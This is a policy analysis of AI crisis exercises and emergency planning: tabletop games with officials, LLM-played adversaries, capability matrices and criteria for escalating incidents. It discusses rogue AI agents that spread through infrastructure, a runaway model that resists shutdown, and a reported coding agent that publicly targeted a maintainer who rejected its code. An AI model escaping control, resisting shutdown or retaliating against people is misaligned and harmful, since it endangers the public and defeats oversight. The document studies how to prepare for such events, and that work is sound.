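The evidence suggests that exercises are good at finding problems, even when the scenario is partly wrong. Whether they lead to a better strategy depends mostly on who receives the report and whether those people have the money and authority to act before their attention shifts.

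### Language models as players

Because exercises take up officials' time, some researchers have tried replacing players with language models. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduces Snow Globe, a system in which models can play the participants, the moderator or both. Its simulation of a tabletop exercise on AI incidents took less than one minute, while a small group of people needs 20 minutes or more for a full game.

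Hogan and Brennen also ran a fictional border crisis 20 times for each of three combinations of leaders, with models playing the leaders. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were instructed to avoid war at all costs, four times with one peaceful and one aggressive leader, and 14 times with two aggressive leaders. Hogan and Brennen warn against taking the exact frequencies seriously. The result shows that the models followed their instructions, but not that real leaders would behave the same way.

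*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a test with human opponents. In November 2025, 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played five turns of an Arctic crisis against a version of ChatGPT acting as Russia. The model combined military, diplomatic and economic pressure coherently and forced the players into difficult trade-offs. Experts on Russia found it too rational. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons or took a disproportionate risk, and it didn't explain its reasoning well enough for players to judge its intentions.

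Wolfe attributes some of this caution to the instructions, which penalised escalation. The evidence is also limited because it comes from a single game with a model that was already dated, and because experts judged the play's realism without a human team to compare it with. Newer models may do better, but they would need testing too.

For now, a human expert with a clear set of technical limits is a safer choice than a language model to play the runaway model in an AI exercise. Nobody knows how closely a language model would reproduce the course of a real escape. It might repeat stories about rogue AI from its training data, or follow the organisers' instructions as closely as Snow Globe's leaders did. A language model can still help by suggesting moves the expert may have missed.

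Simulated players are more useful before the exercise. Organisers could run their scenario dozens of times overnight and rewrite any injects that always produce the same answer. If the scenario describes real weaknesses, they should run the model on their own computers instead of sending the details to an outside company. Snow Globe allows this, and one of the models it supports is small enough to run on a gaming laptop. But the organisers would still need the interior ministry's duty officer to take part, because a simulated player can't show whether she knows she can sign the order.

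## What exercises with officials have found

Officials in Europe and the United States have played through fictional AI crises, sometimes in roles they have held in real life. RAND's Infinite Potential series alone includes at least 53 games across nine scenarios. But many of the players were analysts, academics or students, and games from the same organiser tend to be similar. Before using a finding in its strategy, a drafting team should check who played and how much the designers had decided in advance.

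### FlowGPT in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, developed an exercise for senior officials and ran it once each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty players acted as cabinet members. The designers used RAND's "Day After" method and took the underlying risks from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

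FlowGPT is a fictional frontier model whose developer the government publicly backs and funds. In the first turn, criminals are using it for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government can at least pressure the developer. In the second turn, the government loses that leverage because an equally capable rival model appears with open weights and few safety constraints.

The officials playing struggled to decide whether they faced a crisis. Criminals attack networks every day, and the officials had no agreed threshold for when the pace or scale of attacks became a national emergency. They spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This is strong evidence by the standards of tabletop exercises because it records what officials did, while most findings record only what players said they would want.

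Acting against the developer was also difficult because the state had promoted the company, so the government would have to admit a failure and accept the political and economic cost. The government also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT and relied on what the developer chose to share, which might be biased. Players saw public funding and procurement as a way to get more information, since a ministry that pays for a model can contractually require its developer to share test results. That would have helped with FlowGPT, but probably not with the open-weight rival, whose developer may have had no contract with the state.

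Proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on vulnerable systems. Only the simulated attacks remain useful in the second turn, because a hospital that has found its weak points is safer whichever model the attackers use. The agencies also had no baseline assessment of how vulnerable the country's infrastructure and government systems were, so they couldn't tell what to protect first.

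Players found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence. Sharing information abroad was harder, and players debated whether to keep threat intelligence within small groups of trusted countries or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. Negotiating during the crisis took too long, so they wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

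Some of the discussion was about using the crisis to build lasting institutions while attention and money were available. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) makes a similar argument about international governance. It recommends that governments prepare treaty frameworks in advance, with agreed red lines, and give AI security institutes a formal role in crises. An exercise that Chatham House and AI Safety Asia held in Geneva in July 2026 might have tested these ideas, but no results appear to be public, so the proposals are still arguments rather than findings.

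The FlowGPT results have a similar weakness. All three countries played the same scenario, so they may have agreed as much because of the scenario as because of any shared problem. The designers had the state back the developer, which players were bound to find awkward. The call for independent testing also matches the work of the AI Security Institute, one of the organisers. The call may still be right, but a drafting team should look for support for it from organisers with no testing institute of their own.

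### Four runs of Robot Insurgency

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories, and their motives are unknown.

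Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those 17 played in the same run.

| Run | Players | Current or former officials |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 2 |
| Second | 13 | 3 |
| Third | 12 | 1 |
| Fourth | 11 | 11 |

Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts. When Smith and colleagues report that something came up in all four runs, they mean that one group of officials and three groups made up mostly of analysts raised it.

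The players' biggest difficulty in the first turn was that the right response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also deter a move against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can't easily do all of these, because mobilising against China in the first week would have made it harder to ask for China's help in the second.

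All four groups suggested investing in faster attribution, or working out who or what is behind an attack. They also looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. A drafting team can apply this by marking which actions in its plan officials may take before they know the cause.

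The players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards stronger action, even if it caused disruption of its own. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but didn't know which were vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. To do this, the country would need a list of the systems in use and working contacts with the companies that make them, some of which are abroad.

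In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack the AI agents, but none was sure how. Ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In the two runs that dealt with the public's role, players disagreed about what to ask of civilians. Some thought people should destroy machines that could pose a threat, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse.

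The number of groups that raised an idea is a poor measure of its importance. Only one group said that the agents would probably have compromised the phone and data networks. If that group was right, the government would need secure communications before it could do almost anything else on the list, including the talks with China that all four groups wanted.

Many players thought that an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible by the second turn, and that most of the work had to happen before the crisis. That is sensible, but the designers had already let the agents spread around the world in the week between the turns. Note-takers also looked for capabilities and plans that players wanted, including ones they only implied. This method will always produce a wish list, and players didn't have to work within a budget.

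For a better test, Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in future runs some of the capabilities they asked for, such as rapid attribution, and seeing whether the response improves. If players who know who attacked still can't agree on what to do, a government might do better to spend its money on backup systems than on rapid attribution.

### A race, a pandemic and a hostile campaign

RAND's other scenarios show which of these problems come from rogue AI in particular. Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, involves no attack. US intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support.

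Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the U.S. lead in return for an understanding with China. How quickly players thought they had to act depended largely on how they defined AGI. Those who expected the first to develop AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures.

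This disagreement is partly about which danger matters more, so another run wouldn't settle it. A government should decide on its priorities while it drafts the strategy, or ministers will have the same argument during a crisis. Crisis exercises also don't always lead officials to propose safety measures. Players often recommended more capital for AI companies, looser energy rules, or access to sensitive and even classified data. These proposals might help a country win a race, but some would make it harder to control what the companies build.

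*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI only adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or target the people who might misuse them, and about how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

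Their top priority, however, was better biological surveillance and early warning. This would also help against a natural virus, and it doesn't require anyone to determine how much AI contributed. Health ministries already know how to do this work, so the finding is one of the easier ones to put into a strategy.

In the seven Societal Warfare games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about losing jobs to AI and their worries about AI safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* lists former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers among the players. They had trouble telling protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and sabotage apart in time to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face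 the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems under attack. The US exercises that included only national officials could easily miss this gap.

RAND reports the players' theory that hostile messages succeed because their targets already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. It says the players "found" this, but the evidence is much weaker than that word suggests, because the games included no real public whose opinions could change. Testing the theory would take surveys or experiments. The scenario also presents concern about AI safety as something an enemy exploits, and a government that took this too literally might treat its own critics as a threat.

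RAND has combined observations from 26 games, held between June 2025 and February 2026, in a report on loss of control. Two of its five scenarios are about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula, and a third is about business and civil society. The other two are called Cyber Surprise and Remote Control. Together they extend the series of games beyond Washington and beyond government, which is useful because the first people to notice a loss of control may work for a power company or a bank. There were only about five games per scenario, though, so the total of 26 is a poor guide to how reliable any one result is. The report also records what players believed would be necessary, so it can't show that those measures would work.

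### What the US government did with its own exercises

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, held the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise with the private sector in June 2024. According to CISA, more than 50 experts spent four hours working through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. They came from companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. In this scenario, participants had to defend the AI system. Later exercises added AI models that attack autonomously, which are now a standard part of such exercises.

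The method is still worth copying. CISA used the first exercise to collect material for a playbook on sharing information about AI security incidents. For the second, it brought in companies that use AI in critical infrastructure and tested a draft on them, as CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains. CISA published the playbook in January 2025, shortly after its original deadline. The playbook covers only voluntary sharing between companies and government, which is a small part of what a national strategy needs.

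On 27 April 2026 the US Army invited executives from 14 technology companies to the Pentagon for a half-day wargame. In the scenario, an enemy in a Pacific crisis uses AI to attack Army networks, and the attacks adapt faster than human defenders can respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a loose format in which each executive made suggestions and then took questions from officers and officials. Under the US government's definitions, this was closer to a seminar than a tabletop exercise.

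The Army's stated purpose was to adopt AI agents for cyber defence more quickly, and the executives came from the industry that sells them, so they were unlikely to conclude that the Army needed fewer. The notes of Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, were more interesting. He wrote down 19 points, none of them a product. His main one was that the Army had to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents that act without human approval, and whether to accept more in wartime. A civilian government will face the same question if it wants AI to defend hospitals from cyberattacks at night.

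The Army had also set money aside before the exercise and planned to buy some existing tools and test them with two cyber defence units. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, written by the Army's own press office, gives a target of 30 to 90 days for starting such pilots. The previous exercise, with about 15 chief executives in September 2025, had launched a programme to bring AI to front-line units, budgeting and supply chains.

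Britain's pandemic board had no such fund and left work on most of its lessons unfinished for years. The comparison is slightly unfair, since buying software is easier than expanding social care, and everyone in the Pentagon meeting wanted the same thing. A safety exercise is more likely to produce recommendations that cost a company money or slow it down, but setting aside a budget in advance would still help with the cheaper ones.

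### Members of Congress against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, simulated a Taiwan crisis with members of two House committees. Committee staff also took part, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*. Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played China.

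Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as the software that plans shipments. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than its opponent. The American team spread its defences widely. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then targeted the companies that provide logistics software, and finally the data and AI models that schedule cargo. CSIS's *Red Kraken* concludes that an adaptive attacker will move towards whatever the defender has left exposed.

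That may well be true, but the rules made it very likely. If each side had 30 tokens and the Americans put three on every target, an attacker who moved second could put six on each of five targets and win all five. A human, or even a simple program, could have found this strategy.

CSIS also says the game showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. The attack on the ports resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a real Chinese hacking group, but an agent trained on past Chinese operations should produce something similar. CSIS doesn't describe comparing the agent with human experts on China playing the same game, so its claim is still untested.

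The exercise was more useful for finding neglected targets. A government might protect its ports but overlook the small software company that schedules truck arrivals. CSIS recommends mapping the commercial software, cloud providers and AI systems that military mobilisation depends on, and requiring tested manual procedures for when they fail. Hospitals and ambulance services could do the same.

### Which findings recur

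A finding is more convincing if organisers with different methods and aims reached it separately. Counting how many games reached each finding would give far too much weight to RAND's scenarios, and even the FlowGPT exercises used RAND's method. The table compares the main findings and notes how the design of the exercises may have produced them.

| Finding | Where it came up | What the designers built in |
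|---|---|---|
| Government needs working channels to companies before the crisis | FlowGPT, most of the Infinite Potential scenarios with detailed results, CISA, CSIS | CISA set out to improve these channels; in the other exercises, companies held information or systems that players needed |
| Officials must know which systems are exposed | FlowGPT, Robot Insurgency, CSIS | All three scenarios involved attacks on infrastructure |
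| Government must be able to check technical claims about AI | FlowGPT, Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots | Designers gave players uncertain claims or no independent assessment |
| International cooperation needs preparation | FlowGPT, Robot Insurgency, Societal Warfare | The threats crossed borders |
| Rapid attribution | Robot Insurgency, Societal Warfare | Designers hid or blurred the attacker's identity |
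| Agreed thresholds for a national crisis | FlowGPT | Attacks grew out of ordinary cybercrime |
| A plan for acting against a national champion | FlowGPT | The state had funded the developer |
| More autonomy for defensive AI | US Army | The purpose was to adopt AI agents faster |

The first two findings have the broadest support. Companies own most of the systems and know most about the models, so contact with them would matter in almost any AI crisis. Knowing which systems are exposed helps whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or a rogue model. Neither recommendation depends on predictions about AGI, and a government can start on both this year.

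The case for prioritizing attribution is weaker than it looks from the number of games. Identifying the attacker is critical when a wrong guess could start a war, which is a particular worry for a superpower. A small country whose hospitals are offline will probably need to restore them in the same way whoever attacked, so it should give attribution a lower priority or get help with it from an ally.

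Thresholds are the opposite case, because the finding comes from only one organiser's scenario but players' behaviour provides good evidence for it. Players in other exercises also discussed escalation, but mostly in a different sense. In Viral Uplift, for example, they discussed escalation and deterrence between rival states. Counting these discussions as support would make the finding look stronger than it is.

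Players also kept asking for a plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an April 2025 simulation of a possible loss of control at a frontier developer, run with a mixed group at a university symposium in Washington. It quotes one participant as saying that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the events, and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. But people who face a crisis without a plan will nearly always say that they need one. Of the exercises described here, only CISA's second tested a draft, so a government can't learn from the others whether its own strategy is any good.

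### Has any finding entered a strategy?

No published finding from these exercises can be traced into an adopted national AI safety strategy. Of their results, the CISA playbook comes closest to a policy document and the Army's purchases to a budget. The simulation in Washington informed further research.

Several measures that look like results of an exercise may have had other causes. Germany decided to create its AI security institute three weeks before Shamir and colleagues reported that players wanted independent technical capacity. The German session may have encouraged that decision, or officials may have been planning the institute anyway. No published document seems to connect the session to the decision.

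The order of events is clearer in the American case. After its exercise, CSIS urged Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act for longer than a few months at a time, and supported bills to fund state and local cyber defence. The act already existed, and members of Congress had introduced one of the funding bills a month before the exercise. The exercise didn't produce these measures, though it may have won them more votes.

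It is still early, since most of the results date from late 2025 or 2026 and a strategy takes most of a year to write. Officials may also have used findings without saying so, or put them in classified plans. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that frontier developers also run their own crisis exercises. Outsiders know even less about how those results are used.

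A drafting team could make its findings easier to trace by noting briefly beside each clause which exercise led to a change, what went wrong, and what happened when officials played the same problem again. Beside a clause on shutting down data centres, for example, the team might write that players took 50 minutes to discover that nobody could sign the order. If the next group finds the right person in five minutes, the government has some evidence that the new clause works.

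## From scenarios to capabilities, thresholds and commitments

When a government decides what to fund, it has to weigh the findings from an exercise against floods, power cuts and every other danger it prepares for. It can rank the dangers by likelihood and impact and fund the highest-ranked first. Or it can use capability-based planning, in which officials test what the state must be able to do against many scenarios, without first deciding which is most likely.

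### How Britain ranks its risks

Britain's National Risk Register is a good example of ranking. It covers 95 risks, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then place it on a grid with five bands of likelihood, from under 0.2 percent to over 25 percent, and five levels of impact, from minor to catastrophic. They estimate likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two for malicious threats, which change faster. They rate the impact of a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for example, as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5 to 25 percent.

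The government treats AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses it separately rather than placing it on the grid as a risk of its own. Departments must also show how AI could worsen the sudden emergencies they are responsible for. This works for a cyberattack on a hospital, which is already on the register. A runaway model is harder to place, because it is neither an ordinary accident nor an attack by a known enemy.

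### The case for and against ranking

Mengesha and colleagues argue that ranking scenarios works poorly for AI because experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, dangerous abilities can appear suddenly, and even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as described. A government's preparations for one crisis may be useless in the next.

Their main example is influenza, which topped Britain's register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading Covid. The Cabinet Office acknowledges in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report* that the worst-case pandemic scenario had assumed influenza.

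The ranking was right, though, since a pandemic was the country's most serious risk. The mistake was to plan for only one kind of pandemic. The example therefore supports using several scenarios for each risk more than ignoring likelihood. The Cabinet Office seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Its pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission, and it is reviewing its method to consider several scenarios for one risk, with changes from 2027.

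In 2021 a House of Lords committee criticised the system more broadly, calling it "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it" and recommending general preparedness over attempts to forecast particular risks, as Computer Weekly reported in *Cyber attacks and severe space weather among extreme risks faced by UK*.

Defenders of ranking can reply that a budget has to give some weight to likelihood. A finance minister can't pay for everything that would help in any imaginable crisis, and it would be odd to spend as much on asteroids as on floods. The British government excludes extreme scenarios to keep preparations proportionate. It also maintains stockpiles and response teams that are useful whatever the cause of an emergency, so ranking doesn't rule out planning by capability.

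Experts can also estimate how likely AI is to cause harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts. According to MIT FutureTech, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. The experts estimated that, if organisations and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

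These estimates are alarming but don't help much in ranking the risks, because all 18 would fall in the top two likelihood bands on the British grid. A minister would learn that AI deserves money, but not whether to spend it on laboratories, hospital backups or a team that can shut down a data centre.

A plan that leaves out likelihood can still be biased by its choice of scenarios. Of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national planning, 12 were about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed toward terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that if every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios becomes a hidden weighting. It seems best to use capability-based planning to decide what to buy and rough likelihoods to decide how much to spend, and to publish the likelihoods so that people can challenge them.

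### The capability method, step by step

The method has four steps. Planners choose scenarios, list capabilities, rate each capability in each scenario, and apply a decision rule to the ratings.

To choose scenarios, Mengesha and colleagues use four classes of threat, each with three axes that have two possible values. This gives eight combinations per class, and planners look for a scenario that fits each one. If several scenarios fit the same combination, they choose the most severe.

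| Threat class | The three axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Access to the AI is concentrated or widespread; harm is tangible or intangible; AI has or hasn't begun to improve itself repeatedly |
| Concentration of power | The outcome is intended or unintended; the actor is or isn't authorised to use the AI this way; the AI acts alone or a human approves its actions |
| AI and biology | Intended or unintended; authorised or unauthorised; concentrated or widespread |
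| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended; concentrated or widespread; AI acts alone or with human approval |

The axes make planners consider cases they might otherwise skip, such as an authorised laboratory causing an outbreak by accident. Four classes would give 32 scenarios if every combination had one. Mengesha and colleagues report 28 in their text and 29 in one of their figures. They also rate each scenario's severity (S) as national (1), globally catastrophic (2) or existential (3).

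**Listing capabilities.** A capability is a function applied to a target. For example, "contain × deployment" is the government's ability to cut off a model that people are already using. The full list has 65 capabilities.

Raters break the scenario into moments and look for the first one at which the capability is needed, a well-meaning government would know to use it, and the capability could reach its target. They then judge the capability as if the government used it at that moment, giving reasons before scores. Three of the criteria are yes-or-no gates, and two are three-point scales.

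| Criterion | What raters decide | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Whether the scenario creates a need for the capability | Yes or no |
| Deployable (D) | Whether a competent government could improvise it in time | Yes or no |
| Necessary (N) | Whether the response would fail without it, with no realistic substitute | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much it would change the outcome | 1 (negligible) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) |
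| Externalities (X) | What using it would cost others | 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the risk) |

**Applying a decision rule.** A rule is a condition that a capability must meet in a scenario. The score is the share of scenarios in which it does:

score = (scenarios that meet the condition) ÷ (all scenarios)

| Rule | Condition | What it favours |
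|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = yes, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Capabilities that help without serious harm to others |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | Capabilities that can change the course of a crisis |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | Capabilities that cost only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N = yes, E ≥ 2 | Capabilities with no substitute |
| Worst-case | N = yes, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | Capabilities with no substitute in existential scenarios |

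Elsewhere in the paper, the formula for worst-case insurance starts at S ≥ 2, so a government that uses this rule should state which version it means. None of the rules includes Deployable, but that gate is useful for budgeting because officials need to build a high-scoring capability before the crisis if they can't improvise it.

### What the pilot found

The research team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If a fuller study confirmed this, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk to accept.

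The decisive-only rule gave a different result. Cutting off a deployed model met the condition in 32 percent of scenarios, the highest share, while mobilising institutions met it in only 4 percent. Coordination helps in almost every scenario but rarely stops a crisis by itself.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a single gap could make the whole response fail, and that a state with only some of the capabilities may effectively have none. But they count a capability as necessary if other necessary measures depend on it, which tends to lengthen the list. Partial preparation also has some value to the public, because a hospital with good backups is safer even if nobody can contain the model. Both points weaken the case for funding either a complete response or none of it.

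The pilot also measured the gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62 percent for loss of control, 57 percent for concentration of power, 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyberattacks. Health ministries and cyber agencies already have staff and procedures they can adapt, but governments have little to adapt for a runaway model.

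Mengesha and colleagues' method is more useful at present than their results. They describe the evidence as limited and underpowered, and say their ranking is tentative. They chose the scenarios and gave the ratings themselves, and any effectiveness rating for something no state has tried is an informed guess. The main obstacle to a better study is the expert time it would need, since the full matrix would take thousands of judgements.

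### A small example

The invented matrix below has three capabilities and four scenarios. A dash means that the capability isn't applicable.

| Scenario | Severity | Alert operators of essential services | Restore hospital systems | Shut down a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals attack hospitals with an open-weight model | 1 | E2, X1 | E3, X1, necessary | – |
| AI finds a critical flaw in widely used software | 1 | E3, X1, necessary | E2, X1 | – |
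| AI helps a terrorist group release a virus | 2 | E2, X1 | – | – |
| A runaway model spreads through rented computers | 3 | E2, X1 | E1, X1 | E3, X3, necessary |
| **No-regret score** | | **4 of 4** | **2 of 4** | **0 of 4** |
| **Worst-case score** | | **0 of 4** | **0 of 4** | **1 of 4** |

Under the no-regret rule, the government would start with alerts, fund hospital recovery next, and leave out the shutdown. The shutdown fails the rule even in the scenario where it works, because patients who have nothing to do with the model lose access to their records. Under the worst-case rule, the shutdown is the only capability that scores.

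The disagreement is useful because it shows ministers what they are choosing between. It may also suggest a way to resolve it. If the government paid to keep copies of hospital records at a separate site, the harm from a shutdown might fall from 3 to 2, and the shutdown would then pass the no-regret rule in one scenario.

The matrix isn't enough to set the budget, however. A capability that costs a million euros and one that costs a billion can both score 1 for externalities, because that score covers any amount of money and effort. To choose between faster hospital recovery and a shutdown team, the finance ministry would need prices and at least a rough estimate of how likely a runaway model is.

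### Britain's capabilities assessment and AI scenarios

Britain's National Capabilities Assessment already does something similar for emergencies in general. In 2026 officials compared the government's response capabilities with reasonable worst-case scenarios. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the assessment, with support from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on the findings, but the assessment is internal, so outsiders can't tell what officials found about AI.

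A local version has also revealed gaps between local and national plans. A local version is worth running for AI too, because a national plan may rely on local hospitals or emergency services whose staff have never seen it.

The national assessment still depends on which worst cases officials have written. If none of them involves an AI system that resists being shut down, every capability could do well even though no one has considered how to contain one. Mengesha and colleagues also found that no body was responsible for working out which AI capabilities Britain needs across departments. The incident unit Britain has since funded would be an obvious candidate for that job.

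Another British tool covers a much wider range of futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible worlds, which differ in AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, effects on jobs and global cooperation. The office developed the method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They began with 32 combinations of five uncertainties, removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and voted for the five most diverse and informative. The 2026 update kept the method but treated jobs and adoption as separate uncertainties.

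The five scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and security measures contain most harms, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office does not say how likely each scenario is, and it assumes the British government takes no action, so that departments can test their own policies in each one.

A drafting team could check whether a clause would work in all five scenarios. An agreement that lets officials contact the developer of a dangerous model might work well in "Augmented Growth", where international standards keep systems mostly secure, but it would be much less useful in "Open Frontier", where powerful models are widely available and hard to secure. The clause may still be worth including, but the strategy would need another measure for "Open Frontier".

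These worlds are too broad to test an emergency plan because they don't specify details such as who calls whom outside office hours, so the team also needs incidents like those in Mengesha and colleagues' library. Mengesha and colleagues made a first attempt to combine the two. They judged that each of their incidents could happen in at least two of the five worlds, sometimes perhaps in a weaker form. Few of the incidents fit Slow Burn, so a strategy built on their library would prepare mainly for faster progress.

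### When should an incident move up a level?

Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave out when to use a capability. Escalation thresholds set that point, and European officials lacked them in the FlowGPT exercise. The problem can start with a junior official. Wasil, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that a staff member who receives a worrying report about an AI system may not know whom to tell.

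Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. A government could adapt them for its own use. Officials apply them in order:

1. **Cause.** Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident are they?
2. **Scope.** Does the law exclude this kind of incident, such as military use?
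3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its parameters leak, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, officials assess them together.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread.** Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
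7. **Irreversibility.** Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems share?

Officials escalate an incident if it meets the third criterion, or if it causes severe harm and spreads across borders. They send an alert if a less serious incident reveals a wider risk. Otherwise they discard the incident, meaning that it needs no international response. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. They escalated five, sent alerts for two and discarded three.

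One of the alerts shows how difficult borderline cases can be. An AI coding agent proposed a change to a piece of software, and its maintainer rejected the change. The agent then researched the maintainer and targeted them publicly. Nobody had identified who was operating the agent or which model it used.

The harm fell on one person, so it was presumably well below level 4. It is harder to say whether anyone had lost control. If the operator told the agent to retaliate, this was harassment with a new tool. If the agent retaliated unprompted and the operator couldn't stop it, a strict reading of the third criterion would require immediate escalation. An alert seems reasonable for a single case, but the right answer depends on facts that nobody had.

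A national strategy should therefore include a fourth outcome, in which a named team has a fixed time to find the missing facts. For this incident, the team might get 24 hours to identify the operator. If it failed and the agent was still active, the case would escalate automatically. The same rule would help with an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Gomez and colleagues discarded that case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, but closing a chemical weapon case for that reason would be risky.

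Gomez and colleagues also found weaknesses in existing laws. They say California's law on frontier models counts the theft of a model's parameters as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then it may be too late to contain the model. International health rules offer an alternative, since they require countries to report even one case of smallpox.

Thresholds can also miss harm that builds up from many small incidents. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced sexualised images of people who hadn't consented at a rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might fall below the threshold if judged separately. EU rules address a similar problem by requiring banks to combine technical incidents that have the same root cause.

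Some harms occur continuously, so a fixed threshold for them would be exceeded either all the time or never. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the usual rate of such harms and escalating when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud. This would catch sudden changes, but a government also has to decide whether the usual rate is acceptable.

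Ten incidents make a small test, and the same people wrote and applied the criteria. They chose notable cases, so nobody knows how many false alarms the criteria would produce in an ordinary month. A government could estimate the rate for its own draft thresholds by applying them to a few hundred past reports.

Another option is to settle part of the argument before a model is released. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies write a "national security case" for each model and use it to decide which events to report, including near misses. The paper acknowledges that some events would still be hard to classify.

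### Planning for loss of control

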